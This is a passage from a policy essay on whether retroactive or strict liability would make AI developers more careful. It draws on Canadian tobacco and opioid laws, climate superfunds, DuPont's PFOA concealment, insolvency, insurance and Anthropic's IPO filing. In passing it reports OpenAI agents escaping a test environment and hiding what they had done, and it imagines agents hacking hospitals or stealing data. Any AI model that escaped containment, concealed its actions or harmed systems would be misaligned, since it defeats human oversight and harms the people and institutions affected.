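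British Columbia adapted the act for opioids in 2018. Its claims covered marketing from as far back as 1996, when Purdue introduced the painkiller OxyContin in Canada. In 2022 Purdue's Canadian business agreed to pay C$150 million to the provinces and territories, which had claimed about US$67 billion in the related American company's bankruptcy. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 2024 that British Columbia could sue on behalf of other governments, and in January 2025 a judge allowed its case against other drug companies to proceed as a class action.

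American states and cities have secured opioid settlements worth more than $50 billion, mostly through claims under laws that already existed. A developer that considered only retroactive statutes would underestimate how much governments can collect.

British Columbia also tried to extend the model to technology companies. In March 2024 it introduced a bill to recover the costs of harmful products in general, including social media. It shelved the bill the next month, after Meta, TikTok, Snap and X agreed to work with it on online safety.

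### The climate superfunds

Vermont and New York have tried to charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change, through laws that take their name and much of their logic from Superfund. Vermont's governor let its law take effect without his signature on 30 May 2024, according to Sidley's *Vermont and New York Climate Acts are First in a Wave* (2024). Vermont is calculating the cost of emissions from 1995 to 2024 before it bills anyone. The first demands are expected in mid-2027, according to Pillsbury's *Legal Challenges to Vermont’s Climate Superfund Law*.

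New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, sets total payments at $75 billion over 25 years. *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act* (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024. Each would pay in proportion to its worldwide emissions, whether or not it was at fault.

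The covered period ends in 2024 in both states, so producing more oil in 2026 doesn't increase a company's share of the bill. Unless companies expect a later law to extend the period, neither law gives them a reason to cut emissions. This suits the laws' defenders in court, because they want to avoid a conflict with federal pollution rules. New York says it is raising money for harm within the state, not regulating emissions. In Vermont, a lawyer for an organic farmers' association that supports the law called it "a one-time financial assessment", according to NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*. As in *Turner Elkhorn*, leaving out deterrence helps the legal case for a retroactive charge.

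New York's law has so far failed in court. President Trump told the Attorney General in April 2025 to act against the climate superfund laws, and the federal government sued New York and Vermont the following month, according to *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*. On 31 August 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law overrides New York's act, in a case brought by 22 states and several industry plaintiffs. She saw "very little daylight" between the act and an earlier New York City lawsuit that an appeals court had rejected. A second judge, P. Kevin Castel, ruled for the federal government on 23 September and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law, according to the legal blog Gravel2Gavel.

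New York is appealing the rulings on its climate Superfund law, as *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) reported in late October. A federal court heard two challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not decided them by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*.

The Supreme Court could affect both laws through *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, a related case on whether federal law blocks state-law claims for climate damage. The ruling could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices seemed divided when they heard the case on 5 October (ABC News, 2026, *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*). They also asked whether they had jurisdiction,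 so they might not answer the main question.

The New York rulings were based on the limits of state power, so they would not stop Congress from passing a retroactive AI law. A state that charged AI developers for harm to its own residents would have a stronger legal position than New York, since Congress has passed no AI statute comparable to the Clean Air Act. Congress could remove that advantage by overriding state AI laws.

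In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency added PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the substances covered by Superfund, the federal cleanup law. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the decision on 18 August 2026, according to Gravel2Gavel. Companies can therefore owe cleanup costs for chemicals they released decades before the agency listed them. No comparable law lets an agency extend retroactive liability to AI developers.

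| Law | Conduct at issue | Payment | Sum sought | Sum obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian tobacco laws | From the 1950s | From 2025, in instalments | More than C$500 billion | More than C$24 billion agreed |
| Canadian opioid laws | From 1996 | Agreed in 2022 | About US$67 billion in Purdue's US bankruptcy | C$150 million agreed by Purdue Canada |
| Vermont climate law | 1995–2024 | First demands expected by mid-2027 | Not yet fixed | Nothing |
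| New York climate law | 2000–2024 | Blocked; appeals under way | $75 billion | Nothing |

### The chance of paying

If Congress passes a clause like section 501, a developer has perhaps a one-in-five chance of escaping liability for recent releases on constitutional grounds, and a lower chance if it had clear warning. Whether Congress would pass the clause is much less certain than whether the courts would uphold it. The earlier example assumed a 50% chance of adoption, which seems reasonable only after a disaster that existing law leaves largely uncompensated. At 25%, the $50 million precaution would be worth about $12 million to the developer instead of $25 million.

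The small sums recovered in Canada are only a rough guide to what a developer would pay. The provinces had to build a case about the health of millions of people over decades. Under section 501, a hospital could sue on its own if it could show which agent shut down its computers, so it might recover a larger share of its loss than the provinces did, and sooner.

The Canadian tobacco laws also suggest which conduct is most exposed to retroactive liability. The provinces sued over breaches of duties that companies already owed, and a developer that hides a known hazard today would be an obvious target for a similar law. It can reduce that risk by disclosing and fixing the hazards it finds, without having to guess which bill will pass. Superfund shows that Congress is sometimes willing to make careful companies pay too, but a developer has much less reason to expect this, and so less reason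 to spend more than reasonable care requires.

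## Do delay and secrecy weaken the threat?

A developer that hides a known hazard may pay for it only decades later, or never. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales use thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision made in 1984 by executives at DuPont, the American chemical company. They conclude that polluting may well have been the best choice for shareholders, even though DuPont later paid more than $1 billion for it.

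### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA is one of the two chemicals that regulators added to Superfund in 2024. In the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist found that it enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in the human body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in rats whose mothers had been exposed. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

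In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby towns and found PFOA in it. Executives met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, burning the waste in an incinerator and carrying on as before. They expected the legal and medical departments to favour giving it up, but that would have put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives rejected both options, and DuPont went on to more than double production. An earlier version of the study, Shapira and Zingales (2017), lists a fourth option, to produce less.

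The executives didn't know how much harm PFOA would do. The memo of the meeting records a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, though it omits important findings. It discusses safe levels for employees but not for the people drinking the water. At a trial in 2017, DuPont argued that it had decided not to incinerate PFOA because doing so might release another toxic chemical. The argument failed, according to the 2017 paper, because company documents gave cost as a reason and included plans for preventing such a release.

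### How polluting could pay

Shapira and Zingales estimate that the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, with its running costs discounted to 1984 at 5.6% a year (the 9.8% interest rate on short-term government debt minus expected inflation of 4.2%). They put the harm to health at $369 million (about $350 million in the 2017 version), counting only six diseases among 70,000 people near the plant. Even if their estimate of the harm were ten times too high, the incinerator would have been worth building.

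A company that cares only about profit compares the $18.8 million with the damages and fines it expects to pay. The table shows DuPont's known payments discounted to 1984 at 9.8%, on the assumption that each was paid in the year of the settlement.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
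| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring for residents | About $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal settlement for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | $670 million | $31 million |
| | **Total** | **About $1.14 billion** | **About $97 million** |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Assuming the incinerator would have saved DuPont that whole sum, building it made financial sense only if the chance of being caught was at least 18.8 ÷ 100, or about 19%.

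They sometimes describe the result as a $1 billion penalty in 2017 being worth $100 million in 1984. If DuPont had paid it all in 2017, the penalty would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, and the threshold would have been 41%. The $100 million figure is higher because DuPont paid over 40% of the money in 2005.

If every payment had come ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the threshold would have fallen to 7.4%. If the payments had come twenty years sooner, the threshold would have been about 3% (Shapira and Zingales give 2.5%). For the developer in the earlier example, a delay of 33 years instead of five would cut the value of the $50 million precaution from about $25 million to less than $2 million.

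### The chance of being caught

No document gives the executives' own estimate of this chance. Shapira and Zingales infer that it was below 19% because DuPont's eventual defeat depended on four unlikely events:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He spotted a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents.
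- DuPont's lawyers wrote frank emails about the problem, unaware that the other side could later obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court ruled in 1999 that people exposed to a dangerous substance could claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill.
- The residents' lawyers used $70 million from the settlement to pay people to take part in a health study, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

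If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. That is only the chance of DuPont being caught in this particular way, and another lawyer, a whistleblower or a university study might have exposed it instead. The events also weren't fully independent, since the same lawyer was behind several of them. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected most hazards to stay hidden.

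The 1999 ruling also makes the case more relevant to retroactive liability. DuPont mostly faced ordinary claims under old law, but the residents' class action depended on a right that the court recognised long after most of the pollution. The class action settlement, including the health study and monitoring, accounts for about two thirds of the 1984 value of everything DuPont paid. To foresee it, the executives would have had to predict a change in the law as well as the company's legal exposure.

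DuPont also worked to maintain a low chance of being caught. One of its lawyers ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about PFOA. In 1991 company scientists asked for money to study its effects on people, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." In 1994 recipients of a memo on the subject had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Outsiders learned of the problem only around 2000, and DuPont delayed the largest payment for about sixteen more years.

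By 2003, when the national press began covering the story, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired, according to the 2017 paper. The threat to the directors' careers was therefore even weaker than the threat to the company.

### How far to trust the 19% figure

The threshold depends on several assumptions that could reasonably be different. The $18.8 million includes running costs that continue forever, although DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. The 9.8% rate is for three-month debt, whereas the paper's appendix gives 13.5% for ten-year debt, a more natural match for a distant liability. The calculation also counts payments only up to 2017 and assumes that an incinerator would have prevented all of them, but it could not have removed the PFOA that DuPont had released over the previous 33 years.

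| Change to the calculation | Polluting pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Running costs end in 2013 | 15% |
| Interest rate of 13.5% throughout | 27% |
| DuPont pays another $2 billion in 2025 | 13% |
| Incinerator prevents only half the payments | 38% |

The result holds under each of these changes if the executives put the chance at 10%. Shapira and Zingales leave out damage to the company's reputation, and including it would lower the threshold. On the other hand, they point out in their 2017 paper that a new incinerator might have alerted people to the earlier pollution, which would have made installing one less attractive.

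The argument is weaker on what the executives expected to pay. Shapira and Zingales assume the executives foresaw the full bill, and cite an internal description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue". But the article dates this description to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, and the 2017 paper dates a similar warning to 1992. The 1984 memo mentions corporate liability but gives no figure. The executives may have thought the risk was small.

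It is also only one case, and the documents are public because DuPont was caught. Companies that hid a hazard successfully leave no such record, and neither do companies that took precautions because they feared a lawsuit. The case shows that a large, well-run company can find it profitable to ignore a billion-dollar liability, but not how often this happens.

### The incentive not to look

DuPont's refusal to pay for a study points to a problem that faster courts would not solve. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that its opponents can use. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its agents did $500 million of damage last year. If it leaves its logs unread, victims have a 10% chance of tracing and proving any harm, so it expects to pay $10 million (0.2 × 0.1 × $500 million). If it investigates and writes a report, their chance rises to 60% and the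 expected payment to $60 million. Investigating therefore leaves the company $50 million worse off in expectation, unless it helps prevent further harm.

Kaplow argues that a firm that expects to pay for past harm has a reason to investigate. This holds before a release, when the firm can still fix what it finds. After a release, the findings can't undo harm that has already happened, and a retroactive rule gives the firm another reason to keep quiet about it.

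In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan worries that liability could discourage AI developers from studying their own models. Ramakrishnan argues that this research can help a claimant prove what caused an injury. It can also show that the developer knew of the danger, which makes punitive damages possible. Makers of cars and chemicals face similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test their products and report dangers. Society depends heavily on frontier developers to discover what their models can do, so discouraging their research could be especially harmful.

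Strict liability wouldn't solve this, because evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even make developers more secretive about what causes harm. If a criminal uses downloaded weights in a cyberattack, the victim may never learn which model was involved, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can log its use. Releasing the weights may therefore reduce the developer's expected liability while increasing the danger. Under a negligence rule, a court could treat the riskier choice as careless, which gives the developer some reason to avoid it.

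In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law, which covers claims for injury, the best way to regulate AI. The 2026 article still defends negligence as the main basis for such claims, but argues that developers should also be legally required to investigate risks under independent supervision. Ramakrishnan changed position because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to appear.

Other evidence suggests the concern is realistic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can turn a jury against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, lawyers trying to limit liability have kept investigation findings from being shared. Neither source measures how often AI developers avoid a test for legal reasons.

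### When records help

A careful company can also use its records to defend itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. If a company can show that it tested for a danger and acted on the results, a court is less likely to find it negligent. Without records, a company may struggle to show that it took any care.

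Safety records can help either side in a lawsuit, depending on what they contain. In the case over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, his estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, and cited its published safety results. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already accept internal safety reports as evidence of what a manufacturer knew, and argues that a developer with safety logs has a duty to act on them.

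This defence works best under negligence. Against the strict-liability claim in the AI LEAD Act, proof of careful testing might at most help a developer avoid punitive damages. The defence also helps least when a company finds a serious flaw that would be expensive to fix and intends to release the model anyway, and that company has the strongest reason not to test.

Courts can discourage companies from staying ignorant of their risks. When DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed evidence, the judge decided to instruct jurors to draw conclusions against the company. Delaware courts have also allowed missing records about a company's most important risks to count against its directors, although in 2025 the state legislature made it harder for shareholders to obtain internal documents.

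California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises them if they don't, but the law creates no new liability for the harm itself, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains. The penalty makes it riskier for a company to conceal an incident it has found, though it does less to make the company look for incidents.

### Which AI harms would come to light?

Many AI harms would surface much sooner than PFOA's did. Shapira and Zingales (2017) contrast slow chemical poisoning with plane crashes, after which the public quickly learns what happened and who was responsible. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers would be closer to a crash. The hospital would notice within hours, and if the agent ran on the developer's servers, the developer would probably have logs of what it did. Outsiders can also test a public model, whereas DuPont's neighbours didn't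 know that PFOA existed.

Other harms would be harder to trace. An agent may steal data without the owner noticing, and the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in 2026 tried to hide what they had done. Bad advice spread across millions of conversations may slightly raise the rate of illness or financial loss without giving any one victim a strong case. Even when the victim is known, the cause may be disputed, as in the Raine case, where OpenAI says the teenager already had a mental illness.

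Outsiders can't examine models that a developer uses only inside the company, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Downloaded weights are hard to trace because even the developer may have no record of who used them or how. If a terrorist used a downloaded model to help design a biological weapon, investigators might find the weapon without ever identifying the model.

Courts may help claimants who have weak evidence of what caused their harm. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax the burden of proof when the defendant was clearly careless, as they did for workers with asbestos-related cancers. But claimants still need a plausible defendant, and they may need the developer's own records to show that the developer was careless.

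For frontier developers, tracing is probably a bigger obstacle than delay. If the harm in the earlier example came from downloaded weights, and the chance of a successful claim were 10% instead of 80%, the $50 million precaution would be worth only about $3 million to the developer, even if payment came after five years.

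## What if the bill is larger than the company can pay?

Victims who trace the harm and prove their case can still collect only what the developer has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. John Summers analysed the effect on deterrence in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), and Shavell set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $4 billion would lose the same $4 billion in a $10 billion accident or a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to treat the second as worse. It therefore takes too little care, and the shortfall in care grows with the size of the harm.

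### A developer with $4 billion to lose

In the earlier example, a developer could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. If the rule were certain, the case easy to prove and the payment immediate, a developer that could pay in full would save $100 million in expected damages. A developer with only $4 billion to lose would save 1% of that, or $40 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would refuse. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $5 billion to lose. Under the example's base assumptions, the precaution would be worth about $10 million to the developer with $4 billion, instead of $25 million to one that could pay in full.

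Congress can't solve this by raising the damages, because a $20 billion bill would also cost the developer $4 billion.

Shavell found that when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, negligence gives it more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose courts would treat the $50 million precaution as reasonable care. A developer that took it would owe nothing even if the harm occurred, so it would avoid a 2% chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $80 million. Because that is more than the precaution costs, the developer would take it, and would do so with as little as $2.5 billion at stake. For a developer with few assets, the negligence-like standard in Hawley and Murphy's bill could therefore encourage more caution than the strict liability that Ohm recommended to the Senate. But the developer would still have to guess what courts will count as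 reasonable care.

Retroactive liability can also make a company judgment-proof. Suppose a new statute makes the same developer owe $3 billion for a model it released in 2023. Nothing it does now will reduce that bill, and it has only $1 billion left to lose. The $50 million precaution for its next model is then worth at most $10 million to the developer.

### Precautions that limit the damage

Testing a model before release mainly lowers the chance of an accident. Other safeguards, such as a cap on how many computers an agent can reach or a fast way to shut it down, limit the damage. A company with few assets values these two kinds of safeguards differently.

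Suppose a $50 million safeguard would leave the chance of an accident at 2% but halve the harm, from $10 billion to $5 billion. The expected harm would fall by $100 million, but the developer with $4 billion would gain nothing, since a $5 billion accident would also bankrupt it. If the safeguard instead cut the harm to $1 billion, the developer would keep $3 billion that it would otherwise have lost in an accident. At a 2% chance, that is worth $60 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard. The threat of liability can therefore give a developer a reason to buy containment, but only if the containment reduces the harm enough to keep the company solvent.

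Randolph Beard described an effect in the other direction in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). When a company goes bankrupt, its victims can't collect the money it has already spent on precautions, so they bear part of the cost of those precautions. This can even lead the company to spend too much on them. In the example, however, the effect is worth only 1% of $50 million, or $500,000.

### What the owners could lose

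In bankruptcy, a company's owners can lose more than its cash. They can also lose the part of their shares' value that reflects expected future profits. After the Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 over wildfires, it settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own shares. Managers may also lose their jobs and reputations. Founders with most of their wealth in one company have more to fear than diversified investors.

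This value can disappear before any court rules, though. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion, and an accident would drive away enough customers to reduce that by $6 billion. Avoiding a 1% chance of this loss is worth $60 million, so the developer would buy the $50 million precaution without any liability rule. A retroactive statute could take only the remaining $4 billion. Fear of losing the business is a good reason to expect developers to be careful, but much of that fear doesn't depend on what Congress does.

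### Anthropic's filing

When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned that a severe AI incident could harm customers and the public and expose the company to liability (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It said its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and that the shortage may extend to "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also acknowledged that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got round them before (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

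These statements are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The filing does show that Anthropic has considered that a loss could exceed its insurance.

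The company could pay a large bill without insurance. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), or $131 billion according to Mowshowitz. Its $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. The share sale in November and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion more after costs (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A $10 billion judgment would take about 4% of the roughly $240 billion total.

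The $50 million precaution is also small for a company of this size. Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so it takes in $50 million in less than seven hours. Delaying a model is a more expensive precaution. Anthropic says in the filing that it may postpone or withhold a model that needs more testing, and warns that this could weaken its competitive position.

However, the $240 billion may be gone by the time someone makes a claim. According to Tully, Anthropic has $630 billion of contracts for computing power and can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at about $800 billion. If revenue is lower than expected, these contracts could use up the cash before a court rules on an accident from years earlier.

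In a bankruptcy, the computing suppliers would also compete with the victims for the company's assets. Suppose victims had proved $200 billion of harm, the suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, and all of them ranked equally for $240 billion of assets. Each would get about 37 cents on the dollar, and the victims would collect $75 billion. This is a pessimistic case, because suppliers could rent much of the capacity to somebody else, which would reduce their claims.

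Anthropic's directors may also care about more than its share price. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust run by people with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A threat to shareholders' money probably influences such directors less than it would an ordinary board, though they may also need less outside pressure to be cautious.

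### Developers inside larger companies

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $130 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. Google offers its Gemini models itself, so a court could make the advertising business pay for harm the models caused. People would keep using Google's search engine after an AI accident, so claimants would still have something to collect even if the AI business were worthless. A retroactive rule therefore adds more to Google's potential loss than to that of a company whose whole value depends on AI.

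Victims can't always collect from a developer's wealthy parent company. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), raised $75 billion from its share sale in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If xAI remained a separate subsidiary and one of its models caused a disaster, limited liability would normally protect the rest of SpaceX's assets, unless a court found SpaceX itself at fault. Some companies put risky work in thinly funded subsidiaries for this reason.

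Stand-alone developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to help pay the bill. A developer that depends on new investment can run out of money quickly after a disaster, because investors will hesitate to put in money that might go straight to the victims.

| Developer | Position | Main limit on what victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Part of Alphabet | Size of the whole group |
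| xAI | Owned by SpaceX | Possibly xAI's own assets |
| Anthropic | Stand-alone | Value left after an accident, and suppliers' claims |
| OpenAI | Stand-alone | Value left after an accident, and access to new investment |

Smaller developers are closer to the $4 billion example. They include companies that publish capable models for anyone to download.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could in principle pay victims what the company can't, but Shavell's 1986 article explains why a company with few assets would not buy enough of it. An insurer that charged only the expected cost would want $200 million to cover a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss in full. Without insurance, the developer with $4 billion expects to lose only $80 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The other $120 million of the premium would pay for compensation that victims would otherwise not receive. The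 government could make such insurance compulsory, but only if an insurer were willing to sell it.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 3% of the harm in the example. Insurers have also become more reluctant to cover AI risks. In November 2025, the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

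The main concern is many losses at once, which is also the problem Shavell identified with legal change. A broker at Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used a faulty AI agent, but not thousands of such losses from one developer's mistake.

The exclusions are more likely to affect businesses that use AI than the developers. Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant could seek payment from the deployer if the developer were insolvent, and a deployer whose insurance excludes AI would have to pay from its own funds. Deployers therefore have a reason to demand that developers promise to reimburse them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already made some promises of this kind without an upper limit. Such promises return part of the cost to the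 company that can do most to make the model safe, as long as that company is still solvent.

A retroactive statute might also lead to claims on older insurance policies. General liability insurance often covers injuries that happened while the policy was in force, even if the claim comes years later. After Congress passed Superfund, manufacturers and insurers fought for years over whether policies from decades earlier covered the cleanup. A law that imposed liability for AI injuries from 2024 could lead to similar disputes, because most policies then had no AI exclusion. These policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, so they would be less help to a company seeking compensation for money or data lost in a hack.

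A lack of insurance clearly hurts victims, but its effect on how careful developers are is less certain. An uninsured developer that can afford the loss has to bear all of it, which is a strong reason for caution. However, no insurer inspects its safeguards or charges it more for weak ones.

### Payable, ruinous and uncollectable harm

A payable harm is one the developer can cover and survive. Anthropic or Google could survive losses of tens of billions of dollars. NotPetya, the most destructive cyberattack of the 2010s, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by a White House estimate. At this scale, the judgment-proof problem barely affects the largest developers. Their incentives depend on how likely Congress is to adopt the rule, whether victims can trace the harm, and how long they have to wait.

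A ruinous harm would cost the company more than it could pay and still survive. Anthropic came close to such a claim in 2025, when authors sued it for copying their books. The company was then worth $183 billion and faced damages of up to $1 trillion at trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. The company told the court it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, and did so for $1.5 billion, which its insurance did not fully cover, as Sellers reports. The $1 trillion was a legal maximum, not an estimate of the plaintiffs' losses, so the settlement was not necessarily low. The case shows that the prospect of ruin can make a developer pay quickly, but it is harder to tell whether it makes one more careful beforehand.

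The threat of liability still encourages caution when the harm exceeds what a developer can pay, but it weakens as the harm grows. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.6 trillion on 20 November, when its shares closed at $88.91. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives. If somebody used an AI model to start a pandemic that bad, a developer worth as much as Anthropic could lose at most a tenth of that amount. A precaution that lowered the chance of such a pandemic by one in 10,000 would be worth $1.6 billion to society but no more than $160 million to the developer.

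| Harm | Most a company worth $1.6 trillion could lose | Share of the harm it has a financial reason to count |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $3.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 50% |
| $16 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 10% |
| So large that no court is left | Nothing through liability | 0% |

These fractions are upper limits because they assume that the rule is certain and immediate, and that the company keeps its full value after the accident. In practice, its stock price would collapse before it paid, and the government might rescue it.

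The last row covers human extinction, or a collapse so complete that nobody could enforce a judgment. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. A duty to pay afterwards cannot directly deter this outcome, however wealthy the developer is. The developer's managers would die too, and if they believe the danger is real, that gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than any statute does.

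Liability can still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly when the same precaution prevents smaller accidents. If a developer keeps its agents from escaping a test environment because it fears having to pay damages for hospitals they hack, it also makes a far worse escape less likely. But it has no financial reason to fund a safeguard that would matter only in the worst case, such as research on controlling models much more capable than those it sells today.

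## What happened to care and investment when other firms faced more liability?

Economists have tested the effect of liability on care mainly by studying polluters, because many American factories must report their toxic releases every year and liability rules have varied between states and courts. Their results broadly support the theory. Firms with assets to lose pollute less when they expect to pay for the damage, although the measured effects are often modest. Studies of medical implants and renewable energy show that liability also leads some firms to stop doing useful work.

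### Strict liability and chemical spills

After Congress passed Superfund, most states passed smaller versions for sites the federal programme didn't cover. Some states made polluters strictly liable, while others made them pay only if they had been negligent. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it by 1995. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to test whether strict liability made firms handle chemicals more carefully. They found that it reduced the number and severity of accidental releases.

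An earlier version, Alberini and Austin (1999), explains the severity measure, which is the number of people injured each year in each state by spills of hazardous chemicals at factories and other fixed sites from 1987 to 1995. The average was about 13 injuries per state per year.

Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability cut injuries by about half, once they accounted for why states adopted it. In a direct comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states with negligence rules. Strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries after allowing for lasting differences between states. The likely reason is that states adopted the rule because they already had a problem with spills. To adjust for this, Alberini and Austin estimated how likely each state was to adopt strict liability from its past spills, its industries and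 its residents' education, and then compared injuries with that likelihood.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The result changes sign with this correction, and past spills could influence later injuries in other ways, for example by prompting more inspections. In a separate calculation covering only the states with strict liability, the improvement was much slower, with injuries falling by about 2% for each year the rule had been in force, or 10% after five years.

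The effect also depended on firm size. In states with strict liability, having 1% more small factories (fewer than 20 workers) was associated with 1.2% more injuries, while the number of larger factories made no difference. In states with negligence rules, having 1% more large factories was associated with 1.7% more injuries. This pattern fits the judgment-proof theory, in which strict liability makes large firms more careful but has little effect on firms with few assets.

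The 1999 version suggested that large firms had moved dangerous work into small ones, as Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins had argued in a study of workers exposed to toxic substances. The 2002 article makes a weaker claim, that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but the law had not necessarily increased their number. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1998), Alberini and Austin found that the pattern also varied by chemical: under strict liability, small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills, but the rule made no difference to spills of halogenated solvents, which factories use to remove grease.

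If AI developers respond the same way, strict liability would increase care more at Google or Anthropic than at a small company that publishes its model's weights. The effect could also be weaker than it was for spills, because investigators can usually trace a chemical to a factory but may find it harder to trace harm to an AI developer.

When these firms spilled the chemicals, they knew that strict liability already applied, so the study measures the effect of ordinary rather than retroactive liability. The spill records begin in 1987, seven years after Superfund was enacted, so they can't show whether the federal law itself made firms more careful.

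### When parent companies stopped being liable

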